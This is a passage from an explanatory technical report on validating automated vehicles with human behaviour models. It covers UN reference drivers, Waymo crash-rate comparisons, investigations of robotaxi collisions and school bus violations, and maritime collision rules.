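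A driver model can also be more realistic but less competent. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compares a model trained to imitate 52 days of human driving with agents that learned mostly by driving among copies of themselves. The imitation model had the higher realism score, 0.755 against 0.725, but collided more often and completed fewer journeys. Its extra collisions may not be the kind that human drivers have.

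Researchers have begun to train simulated road users on the realism score itself. *RLFTSim* (2026), for example, uses it as the reward for fine-tuning. This training raises the score but makes it weaker evidence of realism in anything it does not measure. Lu and colleagues had a similar problem with a simulator that lets an engineer adjust each road user's driving style. An early version responded strongly to its speed control, but did so by making 76% of the road users stand still.

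The European project BERTHA instead models the variety of human drivers explicitly. By August 2026 it had released its driver behaviour models in an open-source repository, according to Connected Automated Driving's *Bringing Human Behaviour into Automated Driving Validation* (2026). Developers can use the models in virtual testing, and outsiders can inspect them. The announcement gives no validation figures, so developers who want to rely on the models would have to find or produce that evidence.

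### Making danger frequent and correcting for it

Traffic is mostly uneventful, so a realistic simulator spends nearly all its time on encounters where nothing happens. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng et al., 2023) describes a way to speed up testing by making dangerous behaviour more common and then correcting the result with importance sampling, a standard statistical method.

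Suppose a driver cuts in dangerously in one encounter in 10,000, and the automated car crashes in one in 100 of these. The true crash rate is one per million encounters, so a faithful simulation needs about 100 million encounters to produce 100 crashes. If engineers instead make half of all encounters dangerous cut-ins, the car crashes once in 200 encounters, and 20,000 encounters produce about 100 crashes.

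To recover the true rate, they give each crash a weight, which is its probability in real traffic divided by its probability in the test. Here the weight is 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, and the estimate is

100 × 0.0002 / 20,000 = 0.000001,

or one per million again. The test has produced the same number of crashes with 5,000 times fewer encounters.

The method depends on choosing the right events to make frequent. Suppose one crash in the test happens without a dangerous cut-in, perhaps because the car misjudges a bend. Its weight is 0.9999/0.5, or about 2, so this crash alone raises the estimate from 1 to about 101 per million. The estimate is still correct on average over many repetitions of the test, but any one result can be far off.

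Simulating a whole drive makes this harder, because the weights of successive decisions multiply. If each of 80 decisions were 10% more likely in real traffic than in the test, the combined weight would be about 2,000. Feng and colleagues therefore train their simulated drivers only on the moments that matter for safety. They tested a real automated car on test tracks, with simulated vehicles around it, and report that the method makes evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

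The correction removes the distortion that the engineers introduced, but not errors in the original traffic model. If the model assumes that drivers cut in dangerously in front of this car once in 10,000 encounters, but they do so once in 1,000, the estimate is ten times too low, however many encounters the engineers simulate. This assumption about driver behaviour is built into the weights, where a reader of the safety case may overlook it.

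### Two model drivers in a UN regulation

A behaviour model can also serve as a reference driver. Annex 3 of UN Regulation No. 157, the lane-keeping regulation, provides two models of a "competent and careful" driver as guidance on which collisions count as preventable. They cover another car cutting in, the car ahead changing lanes and revealing a slower one, and the car ahead braking. Both models can brake but cannot steer.

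The regulation calls them performance models 1 and 2, but they are better known as the competent and careful driver model, which comes from Japan's car manufacturers, and the fuzzy safety model. They work as follows in a cut-in.

| | Competent and careful driver model | Fuzzy safety model |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | The other car moves more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane | The predicted paths of the two cars suggest a possible collision |
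| When it brakes | After 0.4 s to perceive the risk and 0.75 s to apply the brakes, once the time to collision is under 2 s | When either of two risk measures rises above zero |
| How hard it brakes | 7.6 m/s² | Up to 4 m/s² for a developing risk, up to 6 m/s² for an imminent one |
| How fast braking builds up | 12.65 m/s³ (full braking after 0.6 s) | 12.65 m/s³ |

Fuzzy logic replaces a yes-or-no judgement with a degree between 0 and 1. If the measure of developing risk is 0.5 and there is no imminent risk, the second model brakes at half of 4 m/s², or 2 m/s².

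The fixed delay in the first model matters most when the other car moves sideways quickly. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a lane 3.5 metres wide has 0.85 metres between its side and the lane marking. If it drifts across at 0.5 m/s, it leaves the permitted zone after 0.75 seconds. The model can begin braking 1.15 seconds later, when the car is about 10 centimetres over the line. If the car swerves across at 1.5 m/s, it is 1.25 metres over the line when the model can begin braking. An attentive person would probably react sooner to the swerve.

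### Testing the models against near-crashes

*Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025) reports the first published test of these models on dangerous events. It applied them to 38 real near-crashes from SHRP2, an American study that recorded more than 3,000 volunteers driving their ordinary journeys for up to three years. In each event a slower car cut in abruptly, and the driver behind had to brake suddenly.

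A search of the database had found 685 candidate events. Researchers on an earlier project reviewed the first 209 with usable data and kept 51. They left out events at very low speed, events where the driver steered instead of braking, and events where distraction contributed. Olleja and colleagues excluded 13 more, mostly because the video was too poor or something hid part of the other car. To reconstruct the other car's path, they marked its position in the video by hand and used radar to correct the distances where they could.

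They then removed the human driver's response. From the moment the driver had begun to brake, the simulated car kept a constant speed until the model braked. The model could also brake earlier than the human had. The other car always followed its original path. They compared the models with the drivers on whether they crashed, when they started to brake, and how far the other car had moved across by then.

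| | Human drivers | Competent and careful driver model | Fuzzy safety model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes in the 38 events | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Events with no braking | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Braked earlier than the human | – | 7 | 28 |
| Braked later than the human | – | 27 | 10 |
| Median difference in timing | – | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Braked while the other car was still in its own lane | 63% | 35% | 71% |
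| Median position of the other car at that moment | 0.23 m short of the line | 0.24 m over the line | 0.30 m short of the line |

The differences in timing and position were statistically significant for both models. In 14 of the events, the cars would not have collided even if nobody had braked, so only the other 24 test whether a model can avoid a crash. The competent and careful driver model crashed in three of those 24 (13%). In all three, the other car was moving sideways relatively fast, which fits the explanation that the model's delay does not depend on urgency.

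The fuzzy safety model, by contrast, was sometimes too cautious. In five events it braked more than two seconds before the human driver, and in one it braked for a car two lanes away. Mattas and colleagues had earlier found that on ordinary German motorways the model often reacted to cars that never crossed the lane marking.

Errors in the reference driver make the pass mark too low or too high. If the reference driver is too slow, a collision that a careful person would have avoided counts as unpreventable, and an automated car that causes it may still pass. If the reference driver is too cautious, it may avoid a collision only because it started braking at a harmless wobble several seconds earlier. The collision then counts as preventable, and the automated car has to do better than a careful human to pass.

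The comparison has weaknesses. The set included only near-crashes, so every human driver in it avoided a crash, and some unlucky or slower drivers are missing. That probably does not explain the result, since only three of the 685 candidate events were crashes, though many of the 685 were also milder. Two-thirds of the drivers in the sample were under 35, and they may not have been especially careful. Some drivers may also have braked for another reason, such as traffic further ahead.

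Olleja and colleagues conclude that the models need substantial improvement if regulations are to include them. They recommend adding a measure of urgency, such as the other car's sideways speed, and validating any new model on near-crashes and crashes as well as everyday driving. Their findings cover only cut-ins, so they provide no evidence that the models do better in the other two situations, though they might.

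### Waymo's reference driver

Waymo has its own reference driver, NIEON, which stands for a non-impaired road user with their eyes on the conflict. It is never drunk, sleepy or looking at a phone, so it is a stricter benchmark than the average driver. In *Modeling road user response timing in naturalistic traffic conflicts* (2024), Engström and colleagues at Waymo described how it times its responses. The driver expects events to go a certain way, and starts to respond once it has seen enough contrary evidence to change that expectation.

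An example with invented numbers shows how a driver's reaction time depends on how the other car moves. A driver thinks there is a 1% chance that the car in the next lane is about to cut in, and will brake once that chance reaches about 50%. Suppose the car drifts slowly, and each tenth of a second of movement is twice as likely from a car that is cutting in as from one that is wandering. The odds start at 1 to 99 and double every tenth of a second, so the driver takes 0.7 seconds to decide to brake. If the car swerves instead, each tenth of a second of movement might be ten times as likely from a car that is cutting in, and the driver takes only 0.2 seconds. Moving a foot to the brake takes further time in both cases.

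This resembles the evidence accumulation models described earlier, and it accounts for urgency, which the competent and careful driver model does not. The response also depends on expectations, so a driver who has seen the other car's indicator starts from a higher probability and responds sooner. However, analysts who apply the model to a real conflict have to decide what the driver expected and when the evidence against that expectation began, and they may disagree.

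Waymo has used the reference driver in reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. In a first study in 2021, Scanlon and colleagues reconstructed 72 crashes from 2008 to 2017 and put Waymo's software in place of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

In a 2022 follow-up, *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon and colleagues compared the software with NIEON, which models an attentive human driver, in conflicts that someone else had started. NIEON prevented 62.5% of the collisions and reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%, while the software prevented 75% and reduced the risk by 93%. The software prevented one more collision in every eight than NIEON did, but the comparison used a small set of crashes from one place.

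Waymo assessed its own driving software, using a reference driver and a simulation that its employees also built. Outsiders cannot rerun the study without the software. The choice of crashes also favours the software. All of them were fatal crashes that happened under human driving, so the set cannot include new kinds of crash that the software might cause and people would avoid, though fleet crash rates can reveal these.

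### "Careful and competent" in British law

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a reference driver but does not specify a model of one. Section 2 requires the government to publish principles for judging whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must be designed to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that roads in Great Britain are safer with these vehicles than without them.

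The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) reports on workshops the government commissioned to find out how the public understands the phrase. The workshops involved 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk, with separate groups for drivers and non-drivers. The participants were not a representative sample, so the study shows the range of views better than how common each one is.

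Most participants accepted the standard once they understood it to mean better than an average driver, though some still found it vague. Most of the drivers thought that the majority of British drivers are careful and competent, but none of the non-drivers in Leicester did. The study recommends criteria equivalent to the standard of "the very best drivers", which the Act's wording does not clearly require. The choice makes a large difference to any reference model, because engineers would set a much shorter response time for a driver in the top 5% of the population than for one in the top half.

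Participants mostly described how a careful and competent driver behaves, and did not mention crash statistics. They said such a driver anticipates hazards, is considerate, drives predictably and communicates with others. Some mentioned "common sense" and intuition, by which they meant sensing from small cues what somebody is about to do. The two UN models cover little of this because they only determine when and how hard to brake in an emergency, so a car could outperform both and still confuse pedestrians at a crossing.

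Participants favoured independent certification and real-world safety data as evidence they would trust, and they distrusted information directly from manufacturers. This is a reason not to rely on a company's own reference driver unless someone independent has checked it. The Department for Transport planned to consult the public on draft principles in spring 2026.

### When a behaviour model can support a safety claim

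Whether a model is good enough depends on the safety claim it is used to support. Simulated traffic must contain dangerous behaviour about as often as real traffic does, or the estimated crash rate will be wrong. A reference driver needs the right timing in emergencies but does not need to wander within its lane like a real person. A high realism score on ordinary traffic does not show that a model meets either requirement.

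The evidence should therefore come from enough dangerous events that the modellers did not use for fitting. The fuzzy safety model avoided a crash in all 24 events used to test it. With so few events, its true failure rate in similar ones could still be as high as 12%, at the 95% confidence level. To show at the same confidence level that the rate is below 1%, researchers would need about 300 such events without a failure.

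However, developers rarely need an exact model if they can show how wrong it can be before the claim fails. In the accelerated test above, the estimate was one crash per million encounters. A claim of at most five crashes per million would still hold if dangerous cut-ins were up to five times as frequent as the model assumes. The developer then has to show that the true frequency is within that limit, which is easier than measuring it precisely. The developer must also do the same check for the severity of the cut-ins.

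A developer can also combine two imperfect reference drivers by requiring an automated car to avoid every collision that either UN model avoids. This test is stricter than one based on either model alone. The car may sometimes have to do better than a careful human, but a manufacturer could accept that standard more easily than a regulator could impose it.

Testing a car with the same behaviour model used to train it can miss errors the software learned from that model. If the simulated pedestrians step back whenever a car edges forward, software trained among them may learn to edge forward, and it will pass a test with the same pedestrians even if real ones would not step back. A second model, built from different data by different people, is more likely to expose the mistake. Both models may still miss the same behaviour if neither team has recordings of people who are used to driverless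 cars. Before relying on either model, the developer should check its predictions against what people do around the actual car.

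## Crash records and accident investigations

Companies and regulators record what goes wrong when automated cars in service encounter people going about their ordinary business. Crash statistics show how often people are hurt. Investigators who study individual events can sometimes identify which assumption about other road users failed.

### Waymo's crash rate

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares its number of crashes, regardless of fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

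| Crashes with this outcome | Human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,023 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Injury in a pedestrian crash | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Injury in a cyclist crash | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Injury in a motorcycle crash | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |

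The counts for the first three outcomes follow from Waymo's published rates. The intervals treat the figure for human drivers as exact, so they reflect only the chance variation in Waymo's count. That is a fair approximation, because they cover billions of miles in these cities.

Confidence intervals matter most when crash counts are small. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data*, an earlier study by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles over 7.14 million miles, against 2.80 for human drivers. The Waymo figure is based on only about three crashes, which a true rate anywhere from 0.1 to 1.2 per million miles could have produced. The rise to the current rate of 0.67 therefore may not mean that Waymo's safety has worsened.

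The latest peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million miles. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* lists its main results as 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, 92% fewer pedestrian crashes and 96% fewer crashes at junctions than the human benchmarks. Waymo's own newer figures are similar.

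Waymo's own researchers developed the method and produce the figures. Scientific journal reviewers have examined the method, and Waymo publishes the underlying data so that outsiders can repeat the calculation. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) notes that analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support Waymo's claim to be safer than human drivers.

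The human benchmark involves more judgement than the count of Waymo's crashes. Police never hear about many minor crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury crash rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's rate would be about 74% lower than the human rate instead of 82% lower. The comparisons for serious injuries and airbag deployments do not use this adjustment.

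Waymo also weights the benchmark towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because busy districts have more crashes. It cannot yet adjust it for time of day, although crash rates are generally higher late at night.

The benchmark covers all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, so comparing the cars with it does not show whether they are as safe as the "careful and competent" driver in British law. Waymo would like to compare its cars with NIEON, its attentive reference driver, but nobody can calculate a crash rate for such drivers because the number of miles people drive in that state is unknown.

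### Who hit whom

The reduction varies greatly with the type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes between vehicles at junctions, while human drivers would have had 404. It had two single-vehicle injury crashes instead of 72. But it had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes instead of 169, a reduction of only 48% (36–58%). These make up nearly half of all Waymo's injury crashes.

Waymo's totals for front-to-rear crashes include both those in which its car was hit from behind and those in which it hit the car ahead. Airbag deployments give a clue to the split, because any front airbags that deploy in such a crash are usually in the car behind. Across all crash types, an airbag deployed in at least one vehicle in 80 of Waymo's crashes, but in the Waymo itself in only about 13. For human drivers, the equivalent figures are 437 and about 288. Other drivers therefore probably ran into Waymos much more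 often than Waymos ran into them. Researchers can check this in the official crash reports, whose numbers Waymo lists.

A driver who hits a Waymo from behind is usually legally at fault, though the Waymo may have contributed to the crash by braking unexpectedly. Drivers behind a Waymo seem to benefit less from its caution than people who cross its path.

The comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo. Police data do not count an untouched vehicle as part of a crash, so including these cases would be unfair to Waymo. But if a Waymo brakes, the driver behind it stops in time and a third driver hits the second car, the crash is missing from Waymo's rate. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas criticised RSS for leaving out the same kind of harm.

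### What the rate can support elsewhere

A crash rate averages over how other people behave at present. For any one type of encounter,

crashes per mile = *n* · *q* · *c*,

where *n* is the number of encounters per mile, *q* is the share in which someone breaks the car's assumptions, and *c* is the share of those breaches that end in a crash. The overall rate is the sum over all types of encounter.

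Suppose that a fleet passes two pedestrians at the kerb per mile, that one in 100,000 steps out too late, and that one in 1,000 of these is hurt. The fleet then injures 0.02 pedestrians per million miles, close to Waymo's rate. A worse car could have the same rate in a town with more cautious pedestrians. If only one pedestrian in a million stepped out late there, but one in 100 of those was hurt, the rate would again be 0.02. Moving that car to the first town would raise its rate tenfold, and no one could have predicted the increase from its crash record alone.

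Waymo's five areas give some idea of how well a crash rate carries over from one city to another. Its injury crashes range from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The percentage reduction therefore varies from 65% to 90%, and Waymo's absolute rate is steadier than that reduction. For another large American city with similar roads and weather, it seems reasonable to start with a guess of 0.5 to 1 injury crash per million miles. That would be a poor guess for a snowy city, since none of the five gets much snow, or for one where pedestrians cross differently.

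A new city's own crash record provides little evidence about serious injuries at first. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two in the 8.6 million miles it has driven there, and about 15% of the time they would have had none by luck. With a benchmark of 0.2 such crashes per million miles, a fleet has to drive about 15 million miles without one before luck becomes an unlikely explanation. Deaths are even rarer, and at the national rate human drivers would have about three fatal accidents in 271 million miles, too few for a useful comparison.

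The record can support a claim about a somewhat larger fleet in the same cities, as long as people there keep behaving as they do now. It is weaker evidence about a fleet ten times the size, because residents might adapt to the cars and the cars would meet one another far more often. The miles were also driven on many versions of the software, so a fault introduced by one update may last only a few weeks and hardly affect the total.

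### Five collisions and the predictions behind them

Two US agencies investigate such events. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and can order recalls. A software recall usually consists of a formal notice and an update. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) determines the causes of accidents and makes recommendations but cannot enforce them.

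In February 2016, a Google test car in Mountain View, California, moved to the right of a wide lane to turn right, but sandbags blocked its way. It let some traffic pass, then moved back towards the middle of the lane at about 2 mph and hit the side of a city bus travelling at about 15 mph. The software had predicted that the bus would yield because the car was ahead of it. The test driver had expected the same, so human supervision did not prevent the collision. Nobody was hurt. Google accepted some responsibility and changed the software to predict that buses and other large vehicles will yield less often than cars.

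In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night and away from any crosswalk. The NTSB found that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at about 44 mph. At that speed, it was about 110 metres away. With the reaction time and braking used in the kerb example, it could have stopped in 42 metres.

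Uber's software classified the pedestrian in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and each time the classification changed, it predicted her path without using her earlier movement. It was designed to allow for pedestrians crossing only near a crosswalk. It detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact but held back braking for a further second, a delay that Uber had added to prevent false alarms. The car also depended on an operator to watch the road, but she was looking at her phone. The NTSB gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's weak safety management as a contributing factor. Uber removed the delay, changed the software to keep an object's movement history and allow for people crossing anywhere, and left the car's factory-fitted emergency braking switched on.

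**Cruise in San Francisco, 2023.** In October 2023, another driver's car threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise taxi, which braked, hit her and stopped. The taxi's software misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over out of traffic, so the taxi drove on for about 20 feet with the woman underneath. Pulling over is sensible after a collision with another car, but it assumes that whoever was hit is no longer in contact with the vehicle. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed their software to make them stay put after similar collisions.

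**Waymo and the towed pickup.** In December 2023 in Phoenix, a tow truck was pulling a backwards-facing pickup at an angle across two lanes. A Waymo predicted the pickup's path wrongly and hit it. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup. The software did not allow for a vehicle moving in a different direction from the one it faced. A human driver might have made this mistake too, but two in a row probably would not have. This is the common-cause failure that Faulkner and Nicholson warned of. Waymo updated its fleet within about a month and filed a recall of 444 vehicles in February 2024.

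**Zoox in Las Vegas, 2025.** In April 2025, a car came slowly out of a driveway towards the lane of an empty robotaxi belonging to Zoox, an Amazon subsidiary. The robotaxi predicted that the car would keep moving forward, and slowed and steered accordingly. Instead, the driver stopped to let the robotaxi pass. The robotaxi braked hard but still hit the car, causing only minor damage. Zoox paused its driverless service, corrected the prediction error and recalled 270 vehicles. Google's software had made the opposite error: it predicted that a driver would yield, but the driver did not.

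In all of these cases except the Cruise crash, the sensors detected the other party in time, and the main technical error was in the software's prediction of what that party would do next. Each company then corrected that particular error, but the corrections do not show how many similar errors remain.

### Why Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses

When an American school bus picks up or drops off children, it flashes red lights and extends a stop arm. Drivers must stop and wait until the bus has finished. A child who crosses in front of the bus relies on the stopped cars not moving.

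In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for a school bus and then drove past it while its stop arm was still out. Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA. The software had a feature to keep the car from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. While the car was waiting for a school bus, the software could classify the car as blocking the bus and make it drive on to clear the road.

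The feature had existed for some time without causing this problem. A software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After the change, the software sometimes classified the car as impeding a bus whose driver had deliberately stopped.

The car had one rule to wait for the bus and another to keep out of the bus's way, and a new prediction method brought the two into conflict, though nothing in the car broke. This is a clear case of what Burton and McDermid call a systemic failure. The engineers who changed the prediction method may well have improved its average accuracy, but they would have found this fault only by testing the new predictions together with every rule that used them.

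The events unfolded as follows:

- **22 September 2025:** A Waymo slows to 5 mph for a school bus and drives on before the arm retracts. Waymo later identifies this as the first known case.
- **17 October:** NHTSA opens an investigation.
- **October:** Waymo's engineers look into a rise in such events and find the cause.
- **5 to 17 November:** Waymo installs a fix across the fleet.
- **24 November:** Tanya Topka, director of NHTSA's defects office, asks whether Waymo has stopped operating at school times, as the Austin school district requested, and whether it will file a recall (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).
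- **10 December:** Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, all of which already have the fix.

The fix made Waymo's vehicles prioritise waiting for a school bus with active signals over keeping out of its way. Waymo knew of 12 citations for the earlier behaviour and no collisions.

The Austin district had recorded 19 violations by then. According to TTNews' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, the district's lawyer wrote that five of these came after Waymo assured the district in a letter of 5 November that software updates were in place. In one, a Waymo drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The update did not reach the last cars until 17 November, so some of the five may have involved cars with the old software. Those cases would not show that the update failed, but the assurance in the letter would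 still have been wrong.

The violations continued after the whole fleet had the fix. *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* (School Transportation News) puts the district's total at 24 by mid-January 2026. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta schools had recorded nine since May 2025. If any of those nine happened before the August release, the change in prediction cannot explain them.

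Waymo says it does better than human drivers around school buses. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* quotes its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, who pointed to more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers in Austin. Waymo may be right, but we can't tell from violation totals without knowing how many stopped buses each group met. Waymo's errors also differ from human ones because a single update gave its whole fleet the same fault, which the cars can repeat at every bus until engineers correct it.

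### A wrong answer from a remote worker

The best-documented case after the recall is from 12 January 2026 and has a different cause. According to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a westbound school bus had stopped just before 8 a.m. on an undivided Austin street with two lanes in each direction. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. It was daylight and the weather was clear.

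1. An empty Waymo approached from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop.
2. Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The Waymo contacted a remote assistance worker with the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another car passed the bus, in the lane to the right of the Waymo.
5. The worker, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo drove past the bus with the arms still extended, and the car behind it followed.

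No one was hit. The software acted correctly until it received the answer. The November fix required the car to stay stopped once it had recognised a school bus with active signals. It could not help here because the car had not identified one with certainty.

The safety argument therefore relied on people in the street and also assumed that a remote worker within the system would read the scene correctly. The NTSB has not yet said why this worker misread it. The worker may have had a poor view or too little time. A car passing the bus just before the answer may also have made it look as though the bus was letting traffic through. According to the Reuters report *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (Shepardson, 2026), the passing cars prompted the Waymo to ask its question. The NTSB gives only the order of events, which does not establish that.

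Even a reliable worker will sometimes be wrong if a fleet sends enough requests for help. Waymo says its cars meet thousands of school buses a week. Suppose they meet 5,000, request help with one in 100, and get a wrong answer to one request in 50. On average, one car a week would then get a wrong answer about a school bus.

A wrong "No" from the worker is also far more dangerous than a wrong "Yes", because the Waymo may drive past children who are crossing rather than hold up traffic for a minute or two. A safer design would let a remote worker tell the car to keep waiting, but would not let the car proceed on a single "No" while its cameras still seemed to show flashing lights or an extended arm. The question could go to a second worker, or the car could wait until the bus moved. The drawback would be an occasional long wait behind a broken-down bus.

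The wording of the question also matters. The worker answered a question about the bus, and the car used the answer as clearance to proceed. A worker who was asked "Is it safe to drive past?" might have looked for children.

Remote workers also do useful things that a car cannot. After a Waymo hit a child in Santa Monica later that month, a worker in Novi called emergency services and then guided the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. The Cruise taxi, by contrast, had pulled over by itself before anyone could check what was under it. US senators have since begun looking into how much robotaxi companies rely on such workers, School Bus Fleet reports.

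### The school buses since January

On 25 March 2026, another Waymo passed a stopped Austin school bus while children were boarding, and the NTSB added the event to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026).

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA again questioned whether the recall had worked and announced an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The agency said that most of the incidents had occurred after November 2025, when the fix was supposedly complete. Austin alone had documented 19 before then, which suggests many more incidents than the public counts from January show, unless NHTSA is counting a narrower set.

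Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging, but schools were closed for the summer during part of that time, and a violation leads to a citation only if a camera records it and the police act on it.

Other people's caution may have helped too. Blad reports that the Atlanta district urged its bus drivers to take extra care when they see a Waymo near a stop. If a driver holds children back until the Waymo has gone, there is no collision and perhaps no violation, whatever the software would have done. This policy-induced shift makes the car look safer than it is. It may not last if bus drivers come to trust the cars or if new drivers don't get the warning.

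The NTSB has not published a final report or determined a probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months from January 2026.

### A child behind a parked car

The Santa Monica collision on 23 January 2026 involved one of the assumptions from the kerb example, that nobody emerges from behind a parked vehicle too late. A nine-year-old girl ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near her school at drop-off time, and a Waymo car hit her. Waymo says the car detected her at once and braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. She had minor injuries.

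The company says that, in its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. That comparison supports the claim that the car responded quickly, but it doesn't settle whether the car should have been doing 17 mph. Federal regulators said that other children and a crossing guard were nearby, and a careful driver might have slowed down on seeing them. Assuming the same reaction time and braking as in the kerb example, a car that slows from 17 to 6 mph travels about 8 metres after the child appears. A car doing 15 mph would have stopped in about 7 metres, before reaching her.

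NHTSA is therefore examining how the cars are meant to behave near schools at these times, including how fast they are meant to drive. The same question would arise under German law on children. Comparing the automated car with a reference driver that starts at the same speed cannot show whether that speed was appropriate.

### What investigators find, and what never reaches them

The fleet drove some 18 million miles, at about 2 million a week, while the release with the school-bus fault was in use between mid-September and mid-November 2025. The fault caused no collisions, so those miles look as safe as any others in the crash statistics. The lack of collisions is weak evidence that the behaviour was harmless. Even if all 33 violations that Austin and Atlanta had reported by late January were independent and equally dangerous, having no collisions would be compatible with a collision risk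 of up to 9% per violation.

Investigations identified the remote worker's wrong answer and the clash between two rules, neither of which a crash rate could have revealed. They also show what a company changed, so others can check whether the change addresses the cause. But investigators see a small and unusual selection of events, which depends largely on who was filming and what the law requires companies to report.

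The two Waymo investigations began in different ways. The one described in NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) followed a crash report that Waymo had to file. Waymo did not have to report the school bus incidents, because its cars had not hit anything. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* cites a media report about an incident in Atlanta, after a television station broadcast video of it. Cameras that record cars passing Austin's school buses revealed most of the later cases. If Waymos had instead been starting too early at ordinary pedestrian crossings, pedestrians would have stepped back and few people would have heard about it.

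Companies also control much of what investigators first learn. Cruise later admitted that its report to NHTSA did not mention that its vehicle had dragged the pedestrian. Waymo's monitoring detected the September event, and its engineers noticed that such events were increasing, which shows that a company can find these faults without a crash. Regulators would learn of them sooner if companies had to report counts of these events as well as collisions. Safety cases use such counts as safety performance indicators.

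Investigated cases, here five collisions and one series of violations, cannot show how common a failure is because they leave out the times when a bus yielded as predicted, or when a prediction failed but the car braked in time. Hindsight also makes the failed assumption look obvious. Before 2016, many engineers would probably have agreed with Google's test driver that the bus would yield.

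## Evidence about encounters between ships

Google's test car hit a bus because its software predicted that the bus would yield. At sea, written rules specify which of two ships should yield. A navigation system still has to predict whether the other crew will follow them, but it usually has minutes to do so, while a car has seconds.

### Which ship keeps clear

The 1972 collision regulations, or COLREGs, distinguish three kinds of encounter between ships under engine power. Port means left and starboard means right for someone facing forward.

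| Encounter | How a crew recognises it | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| Head-on | The ships approach on opposite or nearly opposite courses | Both turn to starboard and pass port side to port side |
| Crossing | The ships' paths cross at an angle | The ship with the other on its starboard side gives way, and if possible does not cross ahead of it; the other stands on |
| Overtaking | One ship comes up on another from more than 22.5° behind the line straight out from its side | The overtaking ship gives way until it is past and clear; the other stands on |

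Crews judge the risk of collision mainly by taking compass bearings. If another ship gets closer while its bearing barely changes, the two will probably collide. At night, each ship shows a red light on its port side and a green one on its starboard side, so a crew that sees the red sidelight of a ship crossing from starboard knows it must give way.

Give-way and stand-on roles apply only between ships in sight of one another. In fog, neither ship may count on the other to keep clear. Fishing boats, sailing vessels and ships that cannot manoeuvre normally have priority over ordinary powered ships in most encounters.

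### Rule 17, and when to stop waiting

Rule 17 covers the stand-on ship. It has three stages, and each rests on a different assumption about the other ship:

1. The ship must hold its course and speed. This assumes that the other crew has seen it, agrees about the roles and will turn in time. Holding course also gives that crew a predictable ship to avoid.
2. The ship may act as soon as it becomes apparent that the other is not taking appropriate action. The first assumption is now in doubt, but the other crew may still turn late.
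3. The ship must act once the two are so close that the give-way ship can no longer prevent a collision by itself. The stand-on crew now has to do whatever will best help to avoid one.

The rule gives no times or distances for moving from one stage to the next. A worked example shows that the safe moment to move on depends on how quickly each ship can turn.

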